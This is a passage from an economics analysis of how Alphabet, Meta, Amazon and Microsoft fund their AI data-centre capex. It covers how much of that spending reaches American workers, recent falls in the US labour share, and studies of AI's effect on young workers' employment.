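In 2025 the four companies could still pay for their capex from their own businesses. Their operations brought in about $580 billion in cash, and their capex equalled about 72 percent of it. Alphabet's accounts show how its use of this money was changing. Alphabet (2026) reports the following, in billions of dollars:

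| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 102 | 125 | 165 |
| Capex | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Buybacks and dividends | 62 | 70 | 56 |
| New borrowing minus repayments | −1 | 1 | 32 |

Out of every $100 of cash from its operations, Alphabet spent $32 on capex in 2023 and $56 in 2025. Its combined spending on buybacks and dividends fell from $60 to $34. Shareholders therefore paid for some of the new data centres by receiving less cash, although Alphabet raised its dividend and cut only buybacks.

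Alphabet didn't need to borrow for its 2025 capex. It had $73 billion left after capex and borrowed another $32 billion. After paying shareholders, it ended the year with $31 billion more in cash and easily sold securities. In effect, it was borrowing ahead of a year of much higher capex. One of the bonds it sold matures in 100 years, and investors ordered ten times the amount on offer.

The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capex, fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and the cost of stocking chips to sell to customers. Microsoft said in July that it expected its free cash flow to stay positive in the financial year to June 2027.

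Amazon's position has changed most. In the twelve months to September 2026, its operations brought in $168 billion, and it spent $42 billion more than that on property and equipment. A year earlier, it spent $15 billion less than its operations brought in.

Meta's long-term debt rose from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion by June 2026 (Meta, 2026). Outside investors are also paying for some of its data centres directly. Meta owns 20 percent of projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it has committed to pay that share of the cost. Other investors will provide the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta will rent the buildings once they are ready. This keeps most of the cost out of Meta's capex, but Meta still bears part of the risk because it has guaranteed returns to the other investors in the Louisiana project if it doesn't renew the lease.

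The people paying for compute include advertisers, shoppers, cloud customers and, increasingly, lenders. Borrowing matters for the historical claim because it lets a company invest before it has made the profit. Alphabet can increase its spending on both machines and wages for a while, whereas Ricardo's capitalist had to choose between them.

### Compute beside staff

Meta is the clearest example of investment and staffing diverging. At the end of 2025 it had 78,865 employees, 6 percent more than a year earlier. Its headcount on 30 June 2026 was 75,472, according to Meta (2026), but this included about 8,000 people affected by job cuts in May, most of whom would leave the count by the end of September.

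| Meta | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | $39 billion | $72 billion | $140 billion (middle of guidance) |
| Employees | about 74,000 | 78,865 | about 67,500 after the May cuts |
| Capex per employee | about $530,000 | about $915,000 | about $2.1 million |

Meta's capital spending per employee has roughly quadrupled in two years, almost entirely because the company is spending more on compute. If Meta had kept all 75,472 employees, its capital spending in 2026 would still be about $1.9 million per employee.

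A company can cut its workforce without cutting its payroll. Meta told investors in October 2025 that pay, particularly for people with AI skills, would be the second-largest cause of its rising costs in 2026, after infrastructure (The Republic, *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026*, 2025). The money is going to a smaller group of highly paid specialists as well as to chips.

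Alphabet's spending on pay also grew much more slowly than its capex. It gave employees shares worth $22.5 billion in 2023 and $25.0 billion in 2025, an increase of 11 percent, while its capex nearly tripled. Shares are only part of what Alphabet pays its staff, but its spending on research and development, much of which normally goes on salaries, rose by only 34 percent over the same two years.

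Amazon and Microsoft have also reduced staff. Amazon set aside $730 million for severance pay in the last quarter of 2025. In an earlier results announcement, Amazon (2025) attributed severance costs mainly to "planned role eliminations", without linking them to AI. In October 2026 the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in a headline that Microsoft's voluntary departure scheme covered nearly 30 percent of its employees. Not all of them will necessarily leave. The headline appeared beside *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), an article on Microsoft's results.

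### Did the job cuts pay for the chips?

Meta pays for its data centres mainly with advertising revenue and debt, and job cuts probably contribute only a little. The best evidence that layoffs help pay for compute is Zuckerberg's remark to Meta employees that more capital for compute leaves less for people. But if each of the 8,000 people affected by Meta's cuts cost the company $500,000 a year, removing all of them would save $4 billion, about 3 percent of Meta's capex for 2026, or ten days of spending. Meta borrowed six times that amount in the first half of the year.

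Layoffs and chip spending could still be connected in another way. A company spreads the cost of chips over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation, so much of the cost reduces its profit long after the purchase. Meta (2026) reported that its costs rose by 68 percent in the third quarter while its revenue rose by 26 percent, and that its operating profit fell by 37 percent. A company in that position has a reason to cut payroll even if it can easily find the cash for chips. The layoffs would then protect its profit from rising costs, including the cost of compute.

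Another common explanation, that technology companies hired too many people between 2020 and 2022, fits the earlier rounds of layoffs better than Meta's cuts in May 2026. Meta was still adding staff throughout 2025, and in September it had 8 percent more employees than a year earlier. If it had too many people by the following spring, some of them were recent hires.

AI may also be doing some of the work those employees used to do, which would be displacement in Acemoglu and Restrepo's sense. That would matter more to workers than a shift in one company's budget, because other companies could do the same. We can't distinguish displacement from cost-cutting by headcounts alone. A company might also lay people off because it expects AI to do more of its work, before the AI is ready.

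### What the companies are reinvesting in

Judging by these four companies, firms easily meet the condition that they reinvest their profits. The four are reinvesting nearly everything their operations bring in and borrowing more. Marx and Keynes worried about firms holding on to their cash, but Amazon's problem is that it keeps too little.

Most of the money goes into equipment that wears out or goes out of date quickly. About 65 percent of the technical infrastructure that Alphabet bought in the third quarter was servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest was data centres, with useful lives of between seven and 40 years. Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors.

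If Alphabet spends $200 billion in 2026 in about these proportions, the servers and networking equipment alone will add about $22 billion a year to its depreciation, slightly more than its total depreciation for 2025. The companies are adding so much capacity that Vivarelli's objection that firms mostly buy new machines to replace obsolete ones doesn't yet apply. It will apply to a growing part of the spending in the early 2030s, when the servers they are buying now need replacing.

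The argument about reinvestment also covers businesses that use AI, such as the furniture maker with its extra $100. The four companies' data-centre spending doesn't show what those businesses do with their savings.

The hyperscalers can't quickly stop spending. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, along with $152 billion of leases that had yet to begin and other obligations, although these agreements run over several years. Its shareholders and lenders will bear much of the loss if the expected returns don't arrive. If they do, Alphabet will have far more profit to reinvest than it had when advertising funded its spending.

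## How much of the money spent on a data centre reaches workers?

American workers have received roughly half of the money spent on investment of all kinds, including pay at suppliers. For an AI data centre, a rough estimate of their share is between a sixth and a third.

### Following a dollar through the suppliers

Suppose the furniture maker buys a $100 saw. The saw maker and every American company behind it divide each dollar they receive in the same way: 35 cents to staff, 25 cents to owners, 10 cents to suppliers abroad and 30 cents to other American suppliers. The saw maker's staff get $35. Its American suppliers receive $30 and pay $10.50 of it to their staff. Their suppliers receive $9 and pay out $3.15, and so on. The payments shrink quickly, and they add up to:

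labour content = 0.35 ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

So workers earn $50, owners about $36 and foreign suppliers about $14. Counting only the saw maker's payroll would miss $15 of the workers' pay.

Real industries divide their money differently, so economists use input–output tables, which list how much each industry buys from every other. In simplified form, the calculation is:

output needed = (I − A)⁻¹ × spending

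"Spending" lists what buyers pay for each industry's products. A is the table of what each industry buys from the others per dollar of its own output, leaving out imports, and I is the matrix version of 1. Multiplying Spending by (I − A)⁻¹ adds up all the rounds of payments, just as dividing by 1 − 0.30 did for the saw. Multiplying each industry's output by the fraction it pays its workers gives total pay.

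Samuels and Senel (2026), in *A Value Chain Approach to Measuring the U.S. Production Structure*, did this for the whole American economy. They work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the country's national accounts. On average from 1997 to 2023, each dollar went to:

| Cents per dollar | Investment | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| US workers with a degree | 25.0 | 24.5 |
| US workers without a degree | 27.7 | 23.5 |
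| US owners of capital | 29.1 | 41.2 |
| Imported parts and materials | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| Finished imports | 10.4 | 5.3 |

American workers received 52.7 cents of each dollar of investment and 48.0 cents of each dollar of consumption, even though about 18 cents of the investment dollar went abroad, compared with 11 cents of the consumption dollar. Owners received a larger share of consumption than of investment, probably because household spending includes a lot of rent, which mostly goes to the owners of buildings and land.

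The method has limits. Samuels and Senel treat everything that isn't pay, including taxes, as income from capital, and they don't trace what foreign workers earn from American imports. The tables also describe average spending, which may not show where an extra dollar would go. If a supplier is already at full capacity, that dollar may raise its prices and profits without adding any work.

American workers also no longer receive a larger share of investment than of consumer spending. Bloesch and Weber (2026), in *Structural Changes in Investment and the Waning Power of Monetary Policy*, ran a similar calculation back to 1963, counting housing and durable goods such as cars as investment. Workers' share of investment fell from 58 cents in the dollar to 46 cents by 2023, while their share of other consumer spending fell from 50 cents to 46.

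Most of the fall came from equipment, because American companies buy much more of it abroad than they used to. Bloesch and Weber split the labour content into two parts:

labour content = labour share of domestic production × (1 − import share)

Using rounded values for the 2020s, equipment has a labour share of 0.60 and an import share of 0.40, so American workers get about 36 cents of each dollar spent on it, down from about 62 cents in the 1960s. They get about 57 cents of each dollar spent on buildings and other structures, and 54 cents of each dollar spent on software and research. The share of data centre spending that reaches American workers therefore depends heavily on whether the money goes mostly to the building or to equipment.

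### What $1 billion buys

A data centre is mostly equipment. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, warn that figures for data-centre construction miss most of the value for this reason. Three economists at the Bank of Italy, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimated the cost of a modern American site for each rack of 72 Nvidia chips. On their figures, $1 billion buys about 220 racks, or 16,000 chips, and the money divides like this:

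| Part of the data centre | $ million |
|---|---|
| Servers, including the AI chips | 667 |
| Electrical systems | 118 |
| Cooling | 84 |
| Building | 53 |
| Land | 27 |
| Other | 53 |

Other estimates put the hardware between 58 and 68 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that a site costs $44 billion for each gigawatt of power its servers can draw, including $30 billion for computing hardware. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the research firm Bernstein puts the cost at $35 billion per gigawatt, with about 42 percent going to electrical, cooling and building work. Carpinelli and colleagues assume that the site buys its electricity from the grid, so a company that also builds a power station would spend more on construction.

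Much of the hardware money is profit. Bernstein estimates that AI chips take 39 percent of all the spending, and that Nvidia's gross profit (its sales minus the cost of making the goods) takes 29 percent, or $290 million of the $1 billion. Nvidia pays its chip designers and its taxes out of that profit, but most of it is left for shareholders. The factories that make Nvidia's chips receive only about 3 or 4 percent of the spending, and the makers of memory chips receive a similar amount. Workers in chip plants therefore share a few tens of millions of dollars with the owners of very expensive machinery. Memory makers' margins have risen sharply since Bernstein made its estimate, and the extra money goes mainly to the companies' owners.

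### How much leaves the country

In *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account*, Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026) estimate that about 90 percent of the high-tech equipment that American businesses invest in comes from abroad. They divide imports of such equipment by total investment in it, which probably overstates the share a little because some imported computers go to households.

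Imports of computers and parts are large enough to affect the growth of the whole economy. The Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1 percent annual growth rate in early 2026, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Without the drag from those imports, AI spending would have contributed about 1.2 points. A study by the economist Michael Waugh, described in Fortune (2026), found that imports of AI-related products had grown by 73 percent since 2023, while other imports grew by 3 percent.

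Some of the money spent on imports goes to American companies. Nvidia's gross profit is about half of what Bernstein thinks a site spends on computing hardware, so it is too large to fit within the 10 percent that counts as domestic. Much of that profit is probably included in the recorded price of the imports, even though an American company earns it. Carpinelli and colleagues also raise the possibility that official statistics miss some of the income American chip designers earn from hardware made abroad.

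### An estimate for American workers

Nobody has published the share of an AI data centre's cost that goes to workers, but the figures above are enough for a rough range. The low estimate assumes that a tenth of the server money stays in the country and that workers get 60 percent of it. It counts the electrical, cooling and other items as ordinary equipment, where workers get 36 cents of each dollar. The high estimate counts these items as construction, where workers get 57 cents, because electricians and pipefitters do a lot of the work on site. It also assumes that a fifth of Nvidia's gross profit goes to American staff, which is a guess.

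| $ million | Spending | US pay, low | US pay, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 667 | 40 | 98 |
| Electrical, cooling and other | 255 | 92 | 146 |
| Building | 53 | 30 | 30 |
| Land | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | about 1,000 | 162 | 274 |

American workers get between 16 and 27 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre. Bernstein's split of the spending, which has more physical infrastructure and less hardware, gives 19 to 33 cents. Both ranges are below the 46 cents they get from the average dollar of investment. If workers got as large a share of spending on servers as they do of spending on ordinary equipment, the high estimate would rise to about 42 cents, so servers account for most of the gap.

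Some of the rest of the money reaches workers abroad, in places such as Taiwan, South Korea, Mexico and Vietnam. If foreign suppliers paid workers half of what they receive, not counting Nvidia's profit, workers worldwide would get around 37 to 44 cents of each dollar spent on a data centre. On the same assumption about imports, they would get about 62 cents of the average dollar of American investment. Half is probably too high for data centres, given the high margins on memory chips.

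### Building it and running it

At an assumed cost of $100,000 per worker per year, pay of $162 million to $274 million would cover about 1,600 to 2,700 years of work in the United States. If the project took two years, that would support about 800 to 1,400 jobs over the period. Only some of these jobs would be at the site, with others in chip design offices and the factories that make transformers and cooling units.

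Far fewer jobs remain once a data centre opens. Dany Bahar and Greg Wright studied about 1,500 American data centres. They compared counties that got one with counties where a company had announced one and then cancelled it, because companies tend to pick places that are already growing. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* reports that employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over the first ten years after a local area got its first large data centre. In a typical county, that means roughly 100 to 200 jobs, counting related industries. Local wages didn't change, while house prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

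Unlike the furniture maker's factory, a data centre is very unlikely ever to pay out more in wages than it cost to build. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack costs $190,000 a year to run, more than half of it for electricity, which comes to about $42 million a year for the $1 billion site. Renting out those racks at the prices cloud companies quoted in October 2025 would bring in at least $1.5 billion a year. Even if all the running costs were wages, they would be less than 3 percent of that income.

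The comparison somewhat overstates what owners earn relative to workers, because customers who sign long contracts get discounts, some capacity sits idle, and the estimate leaves out the engineers who write the software for renting out the machines. Carpinelli and colleagues still think a site can earn back its cost in about a year, which would give the owner money for another one.

### Jobs follow the yearly spending

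An electrician who finishes one data centre needs another to work on. The number of people who build data centres therefore depends on how much companies spend on them each year, not on how many data centres exist:

jobs = yearly investment × labour content ÷ yearly cost of a worker

Yearly investment both adds to the stock of data centres and replaces what has worn out. A country with $1,000 billion of data centres would have to spend $550 billion a year to grow the stock by 40 percent while 15 percent of it wears out. If it decided it had enough and only replaced what wore out, spending would drop to $150 billion. Nearly three-quarters of the building jobs would disappear, even though the country would have more data centres than ever.

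Brandsaas, García and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* that American data-centre investment in 2027 would be $360 billion if companies plan new projects at a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace, and $930 billion if they plan them at twice that pace. If 20 cents of each dollar goes to labour and each worker costs $100,000, this investment would pay for about 700,000 jobs in the first case and 1.9 million in the second.

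This assumes that the totals include servers, as their size suggests. Construction spending alone is far smaller. Our World in Data's *How much is the US spending on building data centers?* puts it at just over $2.4 billion a month in January 2026, or about $29 billion a year. That is roughly 16 times the level of early 2014.

### How long do the chips last?

Ordinary buildings last for decades, so once a country has enough of them, replacing them takes little work. Bloesch and Weber use rates that imply structures lose about 2 percent of their value a year and equipment about 15 percent. Alphabet assumes its servers last six years, which is close to that rate for equipment.

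Others think AI chips wear out faster. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* assumes three years because the chips often last no longer. Heat from constant use may make them fail, and new chips can make old ones uneconomic before they break. Over six years, depreciation on $667 million of servers is $111 million a year. If the servers last only three years, the true cost is $222 million a year, and the company's reported profits are too high until it writes off the difference.

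Carpinelli and colleagues think some of this worry is overstated. Old chips can move to easier work, and a site that pays for itself in a year can afford to replace its servers early. They are more concerned that frequent replacement keeps using up cash, which leaves less for shareholders. Epoch AI calculates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $7 billion a year in total if its computing equipment lasts seven years, and $13 billion if it lasts three.

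Equipment that wears out quickly creates more work, because someone has to make the replacements. But the replacements are mostly servers, without new buildings or power lines. By the estimates above, only 6 to 15 cents of each dollar spent on servers goes to American workers. Replacing the servers at the $1 billion site every six years would support $7 million to $16 million of American pay a year. Replacing them every three years would double that. A country that only replaced equipment in its existing data centres would get much less work from each dollar than it does now.

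### What a labour content near zero would mean

Workers may receive a small share of the money because the supplier charges far more than the work costs, as Nvidia does, or because machines do the work. Only automation would mean that the economy could make compute without people. Bernstein estimates that the same money would buy nearly 19 percent more racks with custom chips, whose designers earn margins of around 50 percent instead of 70. More of each dollar would then go to the people who make and install the racks, even though chips would be made the same way. Money spent at a server factory in Mexico is also missing from the American figures, but the factory still employs people.

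The labour content would reach zero everywhere only if machines did the work at every stage, including mining the copper, running the chip plants, designing the chips and wiring the building. In the estimates above, about two-thirds or more of American pay comes from the building, the electrical systems and the cooling. An AI system that only wrote software and designed chips would therefore leave most of that pay in place. Eliminating the rest would also require robots to do the construction work.

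If machines did all the work of building data centres, the owner of one could spend its income on a second, and the second's income on a third, without paying anybody for work. Each would still need land, energy and materials, so the owners of those would still be paid. The condition that workers earn pay from making the new capital would then fail completely.

A fall in the share of data-centre spending that reaches workers could go unnoticed while total spending is growing. If the share fell from 20 cents in the dollar to 10 while companies doubled their spending, the total pay from building data centres would stay the same. The four largest American builders are increasing their capital spending by about three-quarters in 2026. At that pace, the number of jobs could keep rising for a while even if machines were steadily taking over the work.

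## Do the jobs and income data show a break yet?

If compute spending no longer created enough work to replace what AI takes over, workers would get a smaller share of income, and employers would hire few people for the amount they produce. Both are true of the United States in 2026. But most of the fall in workers' share came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the job losses economists can tie most closely to AI are among young people in a few occupations.

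### A record low, with revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates the labour share every quarter for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of American output. The share was 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, and still 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to the newsletter Popular Information. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8 percent, the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947, according to the BLS's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

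In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that its index of the labour share (2017 = 100) fell from 94.4 to 93.7 in the third quarter. Applying that drop to a labour share of 52.8 percent gives about 52.4 percent. The December revision probably lowers the share by another tenth of a point, because it cut the estimate of businesses' labour costs per unit of output.

Small movements in the series don't mean much, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) keeps revising it. In March, BLS (2026) announced a record low of 53.8 percent for the end of 2025. Its first estimate for early 2026 was 54.1 percent, which was also a record low at the time, so it must have raised the earlier figure in between. In June it lowered the early 2026 estimate to 53.7 percent (Quartz, 2026). In the current version of the index, the share was lower in the third quarter of 2025 than in early 2026.

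The long fall is much larger than these revisions. The index also makes it possible to work out roughly how fast the share fell in different periods:

| Period | Labour share, start to end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 to 2017 | 63.9% to about 56.0% | 0.46 points |
| 2017 to Q3 2025 | about 56.0% to 53.3% | 0.33 points |
| Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | about 53.3% to 52.4% | 0.85 points |

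About 8 points of the 11.5-point fall had happened by 2017, when almost no company used AI to write text or code. The fall over the last year was about twice as fast as the long-run average, but one year is a short time in a series this jumpy, and all of it came in the last two quarters.

### Two bad quarters for different reasons

The labour share is also a ratio of three things that the BLS measures:

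labour share = pay per hour ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

The share falls when prices rise faster than pay, even if nobody works any differently. It also falls when workers produce more each hour and their pay doesn't keep up. The two latest quarters provide one example of each. The pay and price figures in this table are approximate because they are calculated from the bureau's other numbers.

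| Change at annual rate | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour | +3.0% | +2.8% |
| Output per hour | +2.1% | +4.9% |
| Price of output | about +6% | about +2% |
| Labour share | about −5% | about −4% |

In the second quarter, the price of what businesses sold rose about twice as fast as pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) found that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent, or 3.6 percent without food and energy. Preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) show that hourly pay fell at an annual rate of 3.1 percent after inflation. A loss like this isn't evidence that machines were doing workers' jobs, and workers can recover it if their pay catches up later.

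The third quarter looks more like what people expect from AI. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports that output per hour grew at a 4.9 percent rate and labour costs per unit of output fell by 2.0 percent. But productivity often jumps when the economy speeds up, because firms sell more before they hire more, and the economy grew at a 4.3 percent rate that quarter. Over the whole year, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent, slightly more than the 2.1 percent average since 1947.

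AI may have raised productivity in 2025 mainly because companies bought so much equipment and software. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and hours can't explain, slowed from 1.5 percent in 2024 to 0.8 percent in 2025. Output per hour rose more because workers had more capital than because companies found better ways to use it.

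### Where the rest of the income went

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a separate yearly series for the capital share of income in private nonfarm businesses. It covers slightly different businesses and treats taxes differently from the labour share series, so the two shares don't add up to exactly 100 percent. According to *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* (2025), owners of capital received 32.2 percent of income in 1987 and 32.3 percent in 2000. Their share rose to 38.8 percent by 2010, was the same in 2019, and reached 41.1 percent in 2022 and 41.7 percent in 2024.

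Income shifted toward capital in two bursts, one in the 2000s and another around the pandemic. The capital share rose by 0.6 points in the two years after ChatGPT came out, compared with 1.9 points in the two years before.

Corporate profits grew by $74 billion at an annual rate in the first quarter of 2026 and by $401 billion in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Popular Information puts the second increase at 9 percent, which implies that profits were about 15 percent of national income. The figures exclude capital gains, so the second-quarter increase doesn't include the billions that Amazon booked on its stake in Anthropic that quarter.

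AI could account for some of the profit without replacing any workers. By Bernstein's figures, Nvidia's gross profit is about 29 percent of the cost of a data centre. If companies spend $500 billion a year on American data centres, Nvidia's gross profit on them would be $145 billion, or about 0.45 percent of national income. An increase from zero to that level would lower the labour share by nearly half a percentage point if the official statistics count all of it as American income, which they may not.

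### Do owners really get the other half?

A labour share of about 50 percent doesn't mean that owners receive the other 50 percent. DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, an analysis for the Tax Foundation, a think tank that studies tax policy, divided each dollar of the country's gross domestic income in the second quarter of 2026:

| Where the dollar went | Cents |
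|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits | 50.4 |
| Profits after tax, interest and rent | nearly 17 |
| Owners of unincorporated businesses | 6.7 |
| Replacing worn-out buildings, equipment and software | nearly 17 |
| Taxes on production and imports | 7.0 |
| Corporate income tax | 2.8 |

This is income for the whole economy, including government, so the first line isn't the same as the BLS labour share. By the third quarter, employees' share had fallen to 49.6 cents of each dollar, and Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

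DiSalvo and York argue that economists should exclude taxes and replacement costs when calculating shares of income, because neither is anyone's income. On that basis, employees receive 68.3 percent of income, down from a peak of about 75 percent in the 1970s but close to the 69 percent they received in the late 1940s. Owners of capital receive between 22.6 and 31.7 percent, depending on how much of the income of unincorporated businesses is counted as a return on capital rather than pay for the owner's work.

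DiSalvo and York are right about the level of the labour share, and the claim that half of income goes to capital is wrong. Their claim that the labour share has only returned to its earlier level is weaker. In the late 1940s, another 18 percent of income went to unincorporated owners, many of them farmers, and that group now gets 9.1 percent. DiSalvo and York say that recent research treats most of this income as pay for work. If all of it counts as pay, workers' share has fallen from about 87 percent to 77 percent. By DiSalvo and York's figures, the part that clearly belongs to capital has risen from 13 percent to 22.6 percent, and more than half of that increase has come since 2000.

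### Five disputes about measurement

Economists disagree about how to treat several kinds of income, and each choice affects the labour share.

A new tax on production can lower the labour share even when workers and owners earn the same as before. Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist who has reviewed the evidence on the labour share, gives the example of a restaurant that earns $100 after paying for its ingredients. It pays $50 in wages and $10 in production taxes, and the owner keeps $40. Workers get 50 percent of the total, or 56 percent if you leave out the taxes. If the government adds a $5 tax and the restaurant passes it on to its customers, the first figure drops to 48 percent and the second doesn't change.

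Higher tariffs have lowered the labour share in the official series. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), the economist Joel Prakken removes production taxes, which include tariffs, and finds that the labour share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022 but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT and early 2026. This is the best evidence that AI hadn't yet shifted income towards capital, but Prakken's figures stop just before the two quarters in which the official share fell by nearly 2 percent.

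**Depreciation.** This dispute matters more as firms buy more compute, because servers wear out quickly. Suppose a firm has $1,000 of income after paying its suppliers. It pays $600 in wages and needs $100 to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves $300 of profit. It then replaces $100 of wages with AI, spends $80 of the saving on replacing servers and keeps $20 as profit. Workers' share of gross income falls from 60 to 50 percent, but their share of income after depreciation falls only from 67 to 61 percent. The second share is a better guide to how spendable income is divided. The firm's workers lose $100 by either measure, though some of the $80 becomes pay for people who make servers.

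When Americans own their homes, statisticians count the rent they would otherwise pay as income. DiSalvo and York put this at 3.6 cents of the dollar, more than a fifth of the clear capital income. The BLS labour share leaves this rent out, so it can't explain the fall in that series.

A self-employed plumber earns money from both labour and tools. To separate the two, the BLS assumes that business owners pay themselves the same hourly rate as employees and counts the rest of their income as capital income. DiSalvo and York estimate that, under this method, the share of owners' income counted as capital has risen from less than a fifth in 1990 to about half. That share could have risen without any change in the work owners do.

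**Pay in shares.** The national accounts count share-based pay when it is taxed as ordinary income, not when the company grants it. Karabarbounis, in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, cites research showing that between a third and a half of stock options are taxed as capital gains, so they never count as pay. AI companies pay many of their specialists partly in shares, so the official figures may miss some of the money that AI brings to workers. The figures also leave out profits that American companies book in low-tax countries, which makes labour's share look larger. Counting those profits at home would make the fall in the labour share between 1987 and 2008 almost a point larger.

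Karabarbounis calculated the trend in several ways to see how much the choices matter:

| Change in labour share, points per decade | 1952–1975 | 1976–1999 | 2000–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, owners earn the same as employees | −0.8 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Corporations only | +0.4 | +0.1 | −3.6 |
| Without housing | +0.1 | +0.4 | −2.6 |
| Without government | −0.4 | −0.3 | −2.3 |

These measurement choices change the size of the fall in labor's share of income after 2000 but don't remove it. The fall is largest when only corporations are counted, which avoids the problem of self-employment because corporations report wages and profits separately. Part of the corporate fall may be due to tax. After a 1986 reform, many owners of smaller corporations chose to report their income as profit, which Karabarbounis says accounts for about one point of the fall.

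### What AI could have caused

Current AI can't explain the fall between 2000 and 2022. Earlier automation may explain some of it, since Acemoglu and Restrepo found that machines displaced labour faster after 1987 while new tasks restored it more slowly. Reports such as the one in GDN Online also attribute the fall to weaker unions and the move of factory work to cheaper countries.

Weaker unions probably don't fully explain the fall in the US labour share. Karabarbounis looked at countries where more than half of employees have kept the right to bargain collectively since the early 2000s. The labour share fell in most of them, including three of the four Scandinavian countries in the comparison. Whatever lowered it in the United States probably also lowered it in countries with quite different labour laws.

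The burst of capital income in 2020 and 2021 had nothing to do with chatbots either. That leaves the period since late 2022, especially the last two quarters, as the place to look for a break. Prakken calls a falling labour share the "surefire marker" of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents are close substitutes for some workers and are getting cheaper, so companies should end up buying so much more of them that total spending on capital rises while the wage bill shrinks.

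The marker is less reliable than Prakken suggests, because a burst of inflation can lower the labour share too, as it did in the second quarter of 2026. It could also miss AI's effects if AI displaced workers in some jobs while raising pay in others, because the overall share might then barely change. The share can fall while wages rise.

In *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*, the Reuters columnist McGeever (2026) expects AI's gains to go mainly to companies and their shareholders. The data are consistent with this forecast but do not yet confirm it. Stronger evidence would be a fall in workers' share that continued for several years after prices had settled and was largest in the industries using the most AI.

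### Growth with little hiring

In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that American employers had added 584,000 jobs in 2025. A month later, the BLS's yearly revision cut that total to 181,000, or about 15,000 a month. The revised total for 2024 is about 1.5 million, or 120,000 a month. Mutikani reports an average of 63,000 a month in the third quarter of 2026, about four times the 2025 pace but about half that of 2024. The economy lost jobs in November, although economists treated this as a blip.

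Businesses were already increasing output without much more labour before AI was in wide use. Between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2026, nonfarm business output grew by 2.5 percent a year, while hours worked grew by only 0.4 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees signs of a lasting change, which could come from AI or from better use of existing staff. Its earlier analysis was more doubtful because employers had hired heavily in 2022 and then got more out of the people they already had, which they can do for only so long.

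Job growth can be low because employers want fewer workers or because fewer people are looking for work. Wages help to tell the two apart, because employers who can't find staff usually offer more. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reports that pay in Indeed's job adverts was only 2.4 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, which points to weak demand. But demand has stopped getting weaker, as the number of adverts rose by 2.8 percent over the same period after falling by 8.1 percent the year before.

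### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide large changes in particular jobs, so several economists have compared occupations that AI affects a lot with ones it hardly affects.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to the least exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022.

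The 13 percent figure comes from comparing workers within the same firms, so a struggling company that cut jobs across the board wouldn't affect it. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it to help them do the tasks. Pay hardly changed, so companies were adjusting by hiring fewer young people.

Critics point out that technology companies overhired during the pandemic and that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before the decline began. Both would hurt young programmers most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answered this by excluding technology firms and finding much the same pattern. Timing is a bigger problem for them, because the decline started within months of ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised work around it. Some of the early decline therefore probably has another cause.

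The age groups may differ because AI has learned what is in books and code, which is most of what a new graduate can offer, but not the practical knowledge people pick up on the job. If so, older workers are safe only until AI acquires that knowledge too.

*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), by Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale University's Budget Lab, found much less evidence of a break. The researchers measured how quickly the mix of jobs was changing by the percentage of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix at the start of the period. Nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, that percentage was only about one point higher than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and the mix had begun shifting before ChatGPT existed.

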